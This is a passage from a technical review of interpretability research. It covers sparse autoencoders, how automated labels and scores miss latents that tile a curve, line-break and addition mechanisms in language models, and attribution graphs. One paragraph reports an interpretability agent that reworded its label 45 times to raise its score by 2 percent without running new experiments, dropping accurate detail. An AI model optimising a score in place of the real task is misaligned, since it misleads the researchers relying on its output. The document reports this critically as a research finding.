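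Allowing features to add may matter more than the size of the unit. Fel and colleagues also tested a mixture of factor analysers, whose units are subspaces but which assumes that each activation comes from only one of them. On the artificial data it recovered 38 percent of each feature's variance, less than the SAE. When they used the same subspaces but allowed their contributions to add, the figure rose to 88 percent. This shows how badly a method can fail if it doesn't allow for addition when the features do add. It doesn't show that language models add their features, because the artificial data were constructed as sums.

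*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) asks whether SAEs are inherently biased towards certain kinds of concepts. Fel and colleagues build on it and treat every dictionary as a hypothesis about how activations arise. An SAE represents everything as rays, and a BSF represents everything as subspaces of a chosen size, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the model itself uses either unit.

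### Testing whether a unit is atomic

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a test of whether dictionaries find a model's real units. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, each with one direction and a non-negative strength. They also assume that the directions are sufficiently independent and that the inputs cover all combinations of K features. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active entries. A dictionary with a shorter list would need at least 2K active entries on some inputs. For example, an entry for "tree beside a pavement" saves an entry in that scene, but describing a tree on its own then needs a second entry to cancel the pavement.

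Real SAEs are too small to list every feature, so Peng and colleagues also prove that a smaller dictionary should recover the most common ones, if its sparsity is set appropriately. They derive three predictions and test them with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models:

- Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70 percent of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes.
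- SAEs trained on different data should share latents. Pairs trained on five kinds of data shared 26 to 59 percent, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components.
- Large SAEs should contain both general features and their special cases. In three hierarchies, including geography and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general features disappeared as the SAE grew and then came back.

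These results count against the view that larger SAEs only break features into smaller pieces. But a latent can persist without being a complete feature. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, seven latents, one for each day, could reappear in every larger SAE. The theory's assumptions also exclude the circle. Three directions in one plane aren't linearly independent, and using two axes violates the assumption about combinations, because representing almost any day of the week requires both axes at once.

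A similar test for blocks could check whether the same subspace returns when the seed, the dictionary size or the training text changes. Jerpelea and Ananthram compared blocks from two seeds on artificial data and found that they matched almost one to one, except for features prone to splitting. Checking for recurrence alone wouldn't detect a merged block, though, because every run might merge the same features.

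Engels and colleagues' reducibility test could help with that, and the calendar group in GPT-2 would be a good place to try it. A token usually names either a day or a month, so if days and months occupy different planes within the group, the group is a mixture as Engels and colleagues define it and should be split into separate units. If days and months share a plane, a single unit may be correct. Researchers could check this by moving along one direction in that plane and seeing whether GPT-2's predictions about both days and months change.

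## Why automated labels and scores miss latents that share a curve

Dictionaries have too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability: a language model writes a short label for what each latent responds to, and a second model checks the label. This method handles every latent separately. When ten latents cover different stretches of one curve, all ten can get the same vague label, and the usual check may still give that label a high score.

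### The standard pipeline

Most researchers use some version of the pipeline described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote the label. In each excerpt, they marked the active tokens and listed their strengths. The cost was about $200 per million latents.

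A second model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict the latent's activity on other excerpts. In detection, it decides whether an excerpt contains any token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether the right ones are marked. Both tests treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. Paulo and colleagues reason that because a latent is rarely active, predicting when it is active matters more than predicting how strongly.

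The research group EleutherAI described an early version of these tests in a July 2024 blog post. Detection used 50 excerpts that activate the latent, five from each decile of activation strength, and 20 random excerpts that don't. Fuzzing used 70 activating excerpts, with the correct tokens marked in 50 and randomly chosen inactive tokens marked in 20. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on the two kinds of example, so a scorer that always answers yes gets 50 percent.

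### How the pipeline loses the variable

A latent might respond to the number of characters since the last line break. A token averages about four characters, so character 62 of a line comes 15 or 16 tokens after the break. If the active token is equally likely to be anywhere in a 32-token excerpt, the excerpt cuts off the break about half the time for character 62 and more than nine times in ten for character 120. Without the break, the explainer can't work out the position. Even when the break is visible, it would have to count characters, and Parkhamchuk and Payne, who checked labels by hand in a project for the SPAR research programme, found that current models struggle with character-level patterns. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do poorly at describing latents that depend on longer contexts, and left them for later work.

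The choice of excerpts can also lead to a poor label. Suppose the latent's activity rises steadily from character 35 to character 45 and falls back to zero at character 55. The strongest tenth of its activations then all lie between characters 44 and 46, so the strongest excerpts show only the peak of the tuning curve. They may also share something irrelevant, and *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the strongest excerpts are often so similar that the explainer describes their literal wording. Sampling from the whole range of strengths avoids this, but Paulo and colleagues found that it can produce labels that are too broad. Excerpts for a position latent would cover many topics and share little except their line breaks, so "line-wrapped text" would be a natural summary.

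Detection won't show that the label is too broad, because random excerpts come mostly from text without a fixed line width. To score well, the label only has to distinguish wrapped text from other text, not one part of a line from another. EleutherAI called randomly chosen counterexamples "a weak signal for precision" when it introduced the tests.

### Ten latents with one label

Suppose ten latents together cover the positions in a line, all ten have the label "line-wrapped text", and the scorer applies labels perfectly. In detection for any one latent, the scorer is right about all 50 activating excerpts. If one of the 20 random excerpts is wrapped text with lines too short to activate that latent, the scorer is wrong about that excerpt and right about the other 19, so the balanced accuracy is 97.5 percent.

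The test could instead use single tokens, 50 on which the latent is active and 20 on which it is inactive but one of the other nine is active. The label fits all 70, so the scorer answers yes every time and gets a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, which is chance.

The test has to use single tokens because whole excerpts are too long. A 32-token excerpt has about 128 characters. If lines are 80 characters long, every excerpt covers every position in a line, so each latent that responds to a position in such lines is active somewhere in every excerpt. Detection couldn't tell these latents apart even with perfect labels.

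Fuzzing does better here because the wrongly marked tokens come from the same excerpts and usually lie elsewhere in the line. The scorer can't use the label to reject them, so the score falls to 50 percent. But fuzzing can miss the same fault when the feature's values are words in the text. Suppose seven latents each respond to a different weekday, all labeled "days of the week". In an excerpt that mentions Tuesday, a wrongly marked token will usually be an unrelated word, which the scorer can reject using the label.

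EleutherAI also tried generation, in which a model writes new texts from the label and researchers count how many activate the latent. This would reveal the problem with the weekday label, since only about one text in seven would name the right day, but it would miss the problem with the position label, because any full line includes positions in the latent's range.

| Test | Position latents, "line-wrapped text" | Weekday latents, "days of the week" |
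|---|---|---|
| Detection with random negatives | 97.5% | near 100% |
| Fuzzing | 50% | near 100% |
| Generation (texts that activate the latent) | near 100% | about 14% |
| Single tokens, negatives from the same family | 50% | 50% |

In practice, an explainer would probably write "Tuesday", since the word is in every excerpt. Position is harder to label because no word states it. But some calendar latents do get broad labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne mention one whose label, "month names in temporal contexts", scored 95 and 99 percent. The label would score just as high if the latent strongly preferred three of the months.

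A researcher might notice the problem with the position latents by comparing their detection and fuzzing scores. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest in *DECODE* that high detection with low fuzzing means the explainer found the right context but missed a pattern in the tokens. Averaging the scores hides this. Parkhamchuk and Payne average detection, fuzzing and a third score, based on how similar the text embeddings of the label and the excerpts are. If the position latents got 97.5 percent on the third score too, their average would be 82 percent, close to the 84 percent that ordinary labels averaged in that study. Low fuzzing scores are also hard to interpret. EleutherAI found that its scorer failed almost completely on wrongly marked examples, perhaps because the task was too difficult.

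### Line-position latents in real models

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, while studying how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break. Their dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million latents. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks and wrapped text, but the researchers couldn't tell from excerpts how the latents differed.

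To find out, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged each latent's activity at each position in the line. Ten latents had smooth, overlapping tuning curves, with wider ranges further along the line. Two that were active on the same word in one prompt responded to roughly characters 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. They didn't score any automatic labels, so this isn't a test of the pipeline. But it shows that the excerpts weren't enough even for expert readers, so a better explainer working from the same excerpts might not help much.

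Their results also count against treating labels as yes-or-no classifiers. The ten latents closely reconstruct the average activation at all 150 positions because two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the position falls between them. Labels that perfectly predicted when each latent was active would still omit those relative strengths.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of this work with open models and compared the tuning curves with automatic labels. It wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters. For each model, it used a public SAE at the layer where a linear probe best predicted position, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity varied with position.

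| Model | Layer | Highest-ranked latents | Example of a tuning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 2424, 72720, 73327, 126269, 4041 | 126269 peaks near character 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 124789, 114007, 862, 41464, 44341 | 44341 peaks near character 69 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 104860, 72264, 6666, 117724, 22611 | less clean, with more activity at the ends of the line |

In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 latents covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149. GPT-2's curves were less regular, which is unsurprising because models in that family correctly predicted at most 20 percent of the line breaks. T-Tech compared the curves with the labels on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with excerpts and automatic descriptions. It found that the labels were often "only partially aligned" with what the latents track, and plausible even when wrong.

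This is the most direct evidence of the problem in open models, but T-Tech doesn't report what share of labels omit position or how those labels score on detection and fuzzing. It therefore doesn't show that the labels passed the usual tests. A latent that tracks position in wrapped text might respond mainly to something else in ordinary text, in which case its label could be correct for most of its activity.

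The tuning curves are also ambiguous. Every line in T-Tech's data had the same maximum width, so a latent that peaks at character 62 also peaks with about 88 characters left, and the data can't show which of the two it tracks. Gurnee and colleagues used a range of widths, which makes it possible to tell the two apart.

### Bad labels and scores without curves

Automated scores also have weaknesses unrelated to curves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 latents per SAE. In many settings, fuzzing scores were similar for the random and trained models, although the gap was wider in small models. A control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector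 scored near chance.

Latents in a random network probably score well because the network still preserves information about which token it received. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, while latents in random models mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to label correctly, so their labels may be accurate even though a high score isn't evidence of learned computation. When latents share a curve, the model has learned something that the labels omit. Comparing scores with those of a random network helps avoid mistaking a high score for evidence of learning, but it doesn't reveal what the labels leave out.

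Manual checks show how often labels fail overall. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the first 50 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline. They rejected 19 labels:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the latent's inputs when its effect on the output explained it better.
- Three were unclear or too long.
- Two were factually wrong.

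A label that overlooked tiling would most likely fall into the first group, but Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't check whether any of the latents shared a curve. They rejected an 89-word label that listed weekday markers and time ranges, preferring a 14-word summary about temporal information in event announcements. The longer label is harder to read, but it contains the details a researcher would need if the latent covers part of a weekday curve.

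Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers judge whether latents from a 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B were well explained, then used a classifier to extend each researcher's judgments to the remaining latents. This method classed between 45 and 51 percent of the latents as well explained. These percentages are rough because the extended judgments agreed poorly with a reference set that Kim and colleagues built later. On that set, score thresholds alone classed 58 percent of the latents with no coherent pattern as well explained.

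One of their examples resembles the problem with curves. A latent responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own latent. Each label was accurate, and a researcher could see the odd boundary only by reading the two latents side by side. Such arbitrary splits were rare, affecting 18 to 57 latents depending on the researcher. Tiling could still be common, because latents that divide a curve at sensible points would count as properly separate.

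### Neighbours, sweeps and family labels

The most direct fix is to choose harder negatives. EleutherAI proposed taking them from latents with similar decoder directions. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that such latents also tend to have similar labels (rank correlation 0.42), which gives the proposal some support.

Curves complicate this because adjacent tiles are often active on the same token, so the negatives must come from tokens on which only the neighbour is active. EleutherAI acknowledged that its version didn't fully account for this, and left the results in an appendix. Tiles further apart may have very different directions, like the latents for cold and hot in the earlier temperature example, so a search by similarity may miss some of the latents on the curve.

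*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes scoring a latent from its activations, without a label. In one version, a judge must spot an intruder among excerpts that activate the latent. This removes the explainer's errors, but the choice of intruder matters as much as the choice of negatives. Spotting a recipe among passages of wrapped text wouldn't show whether the judge can tell character 40 from character 60.

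Harder negatives can only show that a label is poor. A better label can come from a controlled sweep, which varies one quantity while the rest of the text stays roughly the same. Sweeps are also efficient, since T-Tech's ranking screened each dictionary with a single set of wrapped documents. EleutherAI ran a similar test for a token's position in GPT-2's context and found that fewer than 0.1 percent of the latents in any layer tracked it.

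Choosing which variable to sweep is difficult. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking without a dictionary and made little progress, partly because they hadn't realised that position in the line and line width were separate variables. They used the vaguely labelled latents to decide what to investigate, then used synthetic text to work out what the latents meant. A sweep would be much harder to build for something like the group in Llama that tracks scientific uncertainty, because nobody can set the amount of uncertainty in a passage as precisely as the width of a line.

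Researchers could also label whole families of latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that only the full group of latents that tile a manifold carries geometric meaning. A family label would name the variable once and give each latent its range, for example "characters since the last line break, 35 to 55". To test the label, researchers could show a scorer a marked token and ask which of the ten latents is most active there. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. None of the studies here uses this method. It would also depend on grouping the right latents, and a wrong member could spoil the label for all the others.

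### Agents that run experiments

An agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, could in principle design its own sweeps. Gurnee and colleagues expect that better labels and agents would have sped up their work. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several explanations of a latent, tests them on the SAE and refines them. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that writes texts that should or shouldn't activate the latent, compares pairs that differ in one respect, looks at both weak and strong activations, and can steer the model.

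They compared its labels with Delphi's and with labels from human interpretability researchers, who could also run experiments:

| Average over 27 latents | Detection | Fuzzing | All three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The human labels scored worst partly because they were more precise. One specified that the latent responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". It scored 59 percent on detection, while Delphi's label, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5 percent. The scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might apply detailed labels better. With this scorer, a label such as "characters 35 to 55 of a line" could well score lower than "line-wrapped text".

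That is a problem for agents that use the score as feedback. In one run, the agent reworded its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2 percent gain, without running any more experiments. Over successive versions, its labels also came to resemble Delphi's. So an agent might discover that a latent responds to one stretch of a curve and then drop that detail because the score doesn't reflect it.

Agents are also expensive. At $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, labelling 16,384 latents would cost between about $6,400 and $28,000, compared with about $3 at the price Paulo and colleagues give. Agents would make more sense for a few families already flagged using harder negatives.

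*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer using the latents' activations. In one case, Neuronpedia's label described web development instructions, but texts written from it didn't activate the latent. The new label named the programming language Dart, and texts written from it activated the latent strongly. So feedback from activations can correct a label whose topic is too broad. It may not help with line position, because texts written from the vague label would activate the latent anyway.

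### Scoring strength and sets of latents

Zhang and Wang propose a score, called DAME, that tests whether a label predicts how strongly a latent activates. The scorer uses the label to rank three excerpts that activate the latent weakly, moderately and strongly. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. To check the method, they made 80 synthetic latents and gave each a correct label and an incorrect one. The incorrect label swapped the strong and moderate cases but still correctly described when the latent was active. DAME rated the correct label higher for all 80 latents. An older score based on predicting strengths in fixed bins did so for 67, and yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22.

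DAME is promising for curves because a latent's activation strength falls with distance from its peak. The label "line-wrapped text" doesn't help a scorer rank character 45 above character 38, and "days of the week" doesn't help it rank Tuesday above Wednesday. DAME could therefore show that both labels are too broad, provided the excerpts are short enough or the relevant token is marked. The synthetic test doesn't show whether DAME works on a known family of latents in a language model.

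Zhang and Wang also score dictionaries as sets. They count two latents as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Neighbouring latents on a finely tiled curve can easily exceed that threshold while representing different values, so tiling would count as duplication under this measure. Among the similar pairs they examined more broadly, 21.5 percent were active at largely separate positions, which could be true of either duplicates or tiles.

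Interventions could help separate these cases. In one SAE for Pythia 160M, a latent for "the" and a latent for possessives had similar directions but were rarely active together. Adding either direction raised the score of the same target word by a similar amount, so the two latents seem to serve much the same function in different contexts. If two latents represented different positions on a curve, adding one direction should change the output differently from adding the other.

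*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines how the set of active latents changes when a prompt adds an adjective to a noun. Latents that switched off had label scores close to those of latents that stayed on, though slightly lower on average. Scores for individual labels are therefore weak evidence of whether the set is stable. With a curved feature, some switching is correct, since a change from a mild day to a cold one should turn one tile off and another on. A stability measure that doesn't group latents by family would count that switching as a fault.

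## Circuit tracing through curved features

Researchers use circuit tracing to find out how latents at one point in a model produce later latents and, eventually, a word. If a curved variable occupies ten latents, the trace may show dozens of small effects where the model performs one operation. Line breaking and addition are good tests of how much this matters, because researchers have described each as a circuit of latents and as an operation on curves.

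### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which latents influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the activation vector at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the MLP blocks from that layer onwards. Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million latents predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded easier tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

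Half is too low for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its predicted output. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. The corrections guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

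The other obstacle is attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. It takes the dot product of a token's query with its own key and with the key of each earlier token, and gives more weight to tokens with larger dot products. The head then linearly transforms those tokens' activation vectors and adds them up using these weights. If it gives a line break a weight of 0.8 and a word 0.2, its output is 0.8Mx₁ + 0.2Mx₂, where x₁ and x₂ are their activation vectors and M is a fixed matrix. The weights also depend on the activation vectors, so the output is not linear in those vectors. To make it linear, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the weights at their values on the prompt, along with the factors that rescale activations between steps.

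The direct effect of latent s on latent t is then a single number:

A(s → t) = zₛ (eₜ · J dₛ)

Here zₛ is the strength of s, dₛ is its decoder direction and eₜ is the encoder direction of t. J is the fixed linear map that carries a vector from the token and layer of s to those of t. A latent that writes to several layers contributes one such term for each layer. The edges into t add up to the input of its activation function. The nodes include latents, errors, the prompt's tokens and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20 percent.

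This arithmetic also holds for curved features. If two latents represent a point on a curve as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, the graph splits the point's effect on t over two edges, which add up to eₜ · J(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂). This total is correct up to the reconstruction error. Olah makes the same argument about weights. However, the graph covers only the value that occurs in the prompt. A different value would activate other latents, so the same variable would appear as different nodes.

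To check the edges, Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents in 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model, the results were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged over the following layers. They kept attention frozen in these tests too, so the tests can't detect effects that run through the attention weights. Freezing attention also almost guarantees that direct edges pass, so the real test is whether longer chains hold up.

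### A line break in the graph

Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. They built the graph from their crosscoder instead of a cross-layer transcoder, but read its nodes and edges in the same way. In their main example, earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. In a matching prompt about tin, the line would reach only 46 characters, so the word fits.

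The graph starts with latents for the lengths of individual tokens. These feed latents for the number of characters in the current line and the width of the previous line. The count and width latents together activate boundary detectors, which respond to the number of characters remaining. These detectors appear about a third of the way through the model and don't depend on the next word.

Much later, a latent called a break predictor is active only if the next word won't fit on the line. Its two largest inputs are a boundary detector and a latent that promotes "aluminum". The break predictor is the most influential latent in the graph, raising the probability of a line break and lowering that of "aluminum". The model also has break suppressors, which lower the probability of a line break when the next word just fits.

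The graph gives a sensible algorithm: count the characters, find the line width, work out how many characters remain, and compare that with the next word's length. The researchers didn't have to specify these variables beforehand. But the graph doesn't show how the model compares the count with the width. An attention head does this when it computes its weights, using the count at the current word and the width at the previous line break.

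### The same computation as curves

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95 percent of the variance among these averages. The counts form a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three. The ten count latents tile this curve, and their reconstruction of it has slight kinks near the latents' directions.

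Ten latents for six dimensions is much less than the tenfold excess that Bhalla and colleagues report for diluted groups in Llama. However, Gurnee and colleagues chose only latents whose activity varied smoothly and strongly with the count, so the ten leave out others in the dictionary. Three latents in the dictionary respond to roughly the same range, about 20 to 45 characters. One is active for all line widths, another is more active on long lines, and the third is more active on lines close to their limit.

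The tiling also seems fairly stable. Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of three sizes and found count latents with very similar ranges in each. For this curve at least, that is evidence against the worry that larger dictionaries will keep dividing a curve more finely. They suggest that the start of the line fixes the position of the first tile, and so of the rest. A circle has no such starting point, so its tiles might still shift from one dictionary to another. The comparison varied dictionary size, and a test of reproducibility would also vary the random seed.

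The curve explains how the model can compare count with width. Suppose, to simplify, that a count of i lies on a circle at angle ωi, and a width of k lies on a matching circle at angle ωk. If an attention head turns the count forward by ωε before taking the dot product, the result is

cos(ω(i + ε − k))

This is largest when k − i = ε, so the same head can detect that ε characters remain on a line of any width.

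Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do nearly this. They trained probes for each count and each width and compared the probes' directions. In the activation space, the cosine similarity between a count and a width peaks at only about 0.25, when the two are equal. After the query and key matrices of one such head transform the directions, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

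Extra dimensions make the comparison more sensitive to small differences. If the circle took 300 characters to complete, being ten characters away from the best match would lower the score by only 2 percent. With two more planes of equal weight, in which the curve circles two and three times as fast, the score would fall by 10 percent. A linear map can still slide this curve along itself, which is impossible for most curves, by rotating each plane at its own rate. The measured curve is close to this form, since sines and cosines explain at most 10 percent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

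The model uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One head produces similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but the other heads' outputs vary most in different ranges, so the sum of all the outputs distinguishes the two cases. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but together the heads trace an evenly spaced curve. Two principal components capture 92 percent of the variance in the number of characters remaining.

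Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next token in almost perpendicular subspaces. Both numbers can therefore be read from the sum of the two vectors, and a flat boundary can separate the cases where the token fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations in three dimensions and applied it to real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91 percent of the time. Some errors occur because the model doesn't always predict the next token correctly.

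### What a linear probe misses

A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. A high R² means that the count rises steadily along some direction, and the points may also vary in other directions that the model uses. On the helix (cos t, sin t, t), for example, projecting onto the third axis recovers t perfectly, even though the points wind through three dimensions. If the count did lie on a straight line, one principal component would hold nearly all the variance of the averages, but it takes six to reach 95 percent.

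The probe's R² of 0.985 leaves a typical error of four or five characters, depending on the mix of line widths. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to pick the exact count did about as well, with a root mean squared error of 5, so the probe's remaining error isn't a reason to prefer the curve.

They give two other reasons why a single direction would work badly for the model. First, a head comparing two numbers on single directions could only multiply them, and the product ik keeps rising with i without marking the point where the line is full. This seems too strong, because activations may also contain a constant component. A head could then turn the count i into the query (i, 1) and the width k into the key (1, −k), whose dot product is i − k. The second reason, resolution, is more convincing. Keeping 150 values clearly apart along one ray requires some very long vectors, and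 the model's normalization steps would then shrink the differences between them. A curve can keep the values apart using vectors of similar length.

Interventions show that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Removing it from one early layer greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Similar tests on the plane for characters remaining worked. Researchers could measure how much the curve adds by comparing these changes with changes along the linear probe's direction alone.

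Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to interfere with the model's line breaking. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in records of changes to code. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the line break. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, but a few, mainly ones that occur in code, lowered it much more. Many of those also drew attention away from the previous line break. An attribution graph couldn't have predicted this, because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

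### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, latents for the last digits 6 and 9 activate a latent for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other latents respond to the numbers' rough sizes and lead to a latent for sums near 92. A third path has intermediate precision. The paths combine to give 95.

The latent for the pair of digits is what they call a lookup-table latent, and a simple argument shows why the model needs something like it. A latent's input is a part that depends on the first number plus a part that depends on the second, so

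p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate a latent, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must activate it too. So no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of latents. Reversing the latents for the final 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but a last digit that looks as though the model had added 9 and 9. Reversing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

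Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the shape of the numbers instead. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation vector for a number a as a linear function of a itself and of

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this shape a generalized helix. It combines a straight line with four circles, and the circle for T = 10 gives the last digit.

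To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation vector with the helix's approximation of the correct number's vector. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer. The helix has nine terms, so they compared it with nine principal components and a nine-term polynomial, using the best layer for each method.

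| Task | Actual vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the effect of the actual vector, more than the principal components do. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no such effect. But for division and multiplication, the original helix does little or no better than the polynomial, so GPT-J probably uses other structures for those tasks.

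Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by turning the circles, using an algorithm known as the Clock. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is at six-tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position for 5. On the circle for T = 100, they add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 93. Neighbouring digits on the T = 10 circle are 36 degrees apart, so the model can use that circle to correct the last digit of the approximate sum from the T = 100 circle.

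In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know how the MLPs build it. Adding angles requires products such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and they could not isolate this multiplication in the model.

### Whether the two accounts describe one mechanism

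In both accounts, the variables are an approximate sum and a last digit, which the model computes separately and then combines. Ameisen and colleagues compare the two accounts and describe their latents as showing high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. Some of these latents also respond to pairs of numbers in patterns similar to those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons.

The two accounts may also describe the same steps. Both need a nonlinear step at the same place, because a linear map can't multiply cosines and a single latent can't detect a sum. A transcoder may represent that step with lookup-table latents. Each would respond to one region of the possible digit pairs and push the output towards the right point on the sum's circle.

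That is only a hypothesis, because the two studies have no model in common. The graphs come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Anthropic's 18-layer model, and Ameisen and colleagues didn't look for a helix in either. The evidence for the Clock is most detailed in GPT-J. In Llama 3.1 8B the sum's helix has less effect on the answer, which Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to a different kind of MLP. They also accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. Some of Haiku's latents also don't fit a set of circles, such as one that promotes any number starting with 9, including 9, 95 and 950.

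Nikankin and colleagues, whom both studies cite, had earlier examined arithmetic in the same three open models and concluded that the models rely on a collection of rules of thumb, not a single algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues find their own results broadly consistent with that view and call the circuit in Haiku a "Graph of Heuristics". The disagreement over whether models use rules or a rotation may be partly about words, since a large enough set of rules about last digits would carry out a rotation. But the difference would matter for new cases, because a real rotation should handle every pair of digits with the same weights, while separate rules could fail on some pairs and not others.

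A good test would apply both methods to one open model. Researchers could check whether the decoder directions of the latents for "the sum ends in 0" through "the sum ends in 9" form a circle in the right order. They could then rotate the activation around that circle and see whether the lookup-table latents predict the new answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes attribution graphs for popular open models, so the graphs should be fairly easy to produce.

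### Feature-manifold duality and the complexity tax

For line breaking, the latent and geometric descriptions both apply to the same model. Gurnee and colleagues call this feature-manifold duality. The strengths of the ten count latents and the position on the curve determine each other, apart from reconstruction error. A boundary head can be described as a table of weights between count latents and width latents or, geometrically, as a rotation.

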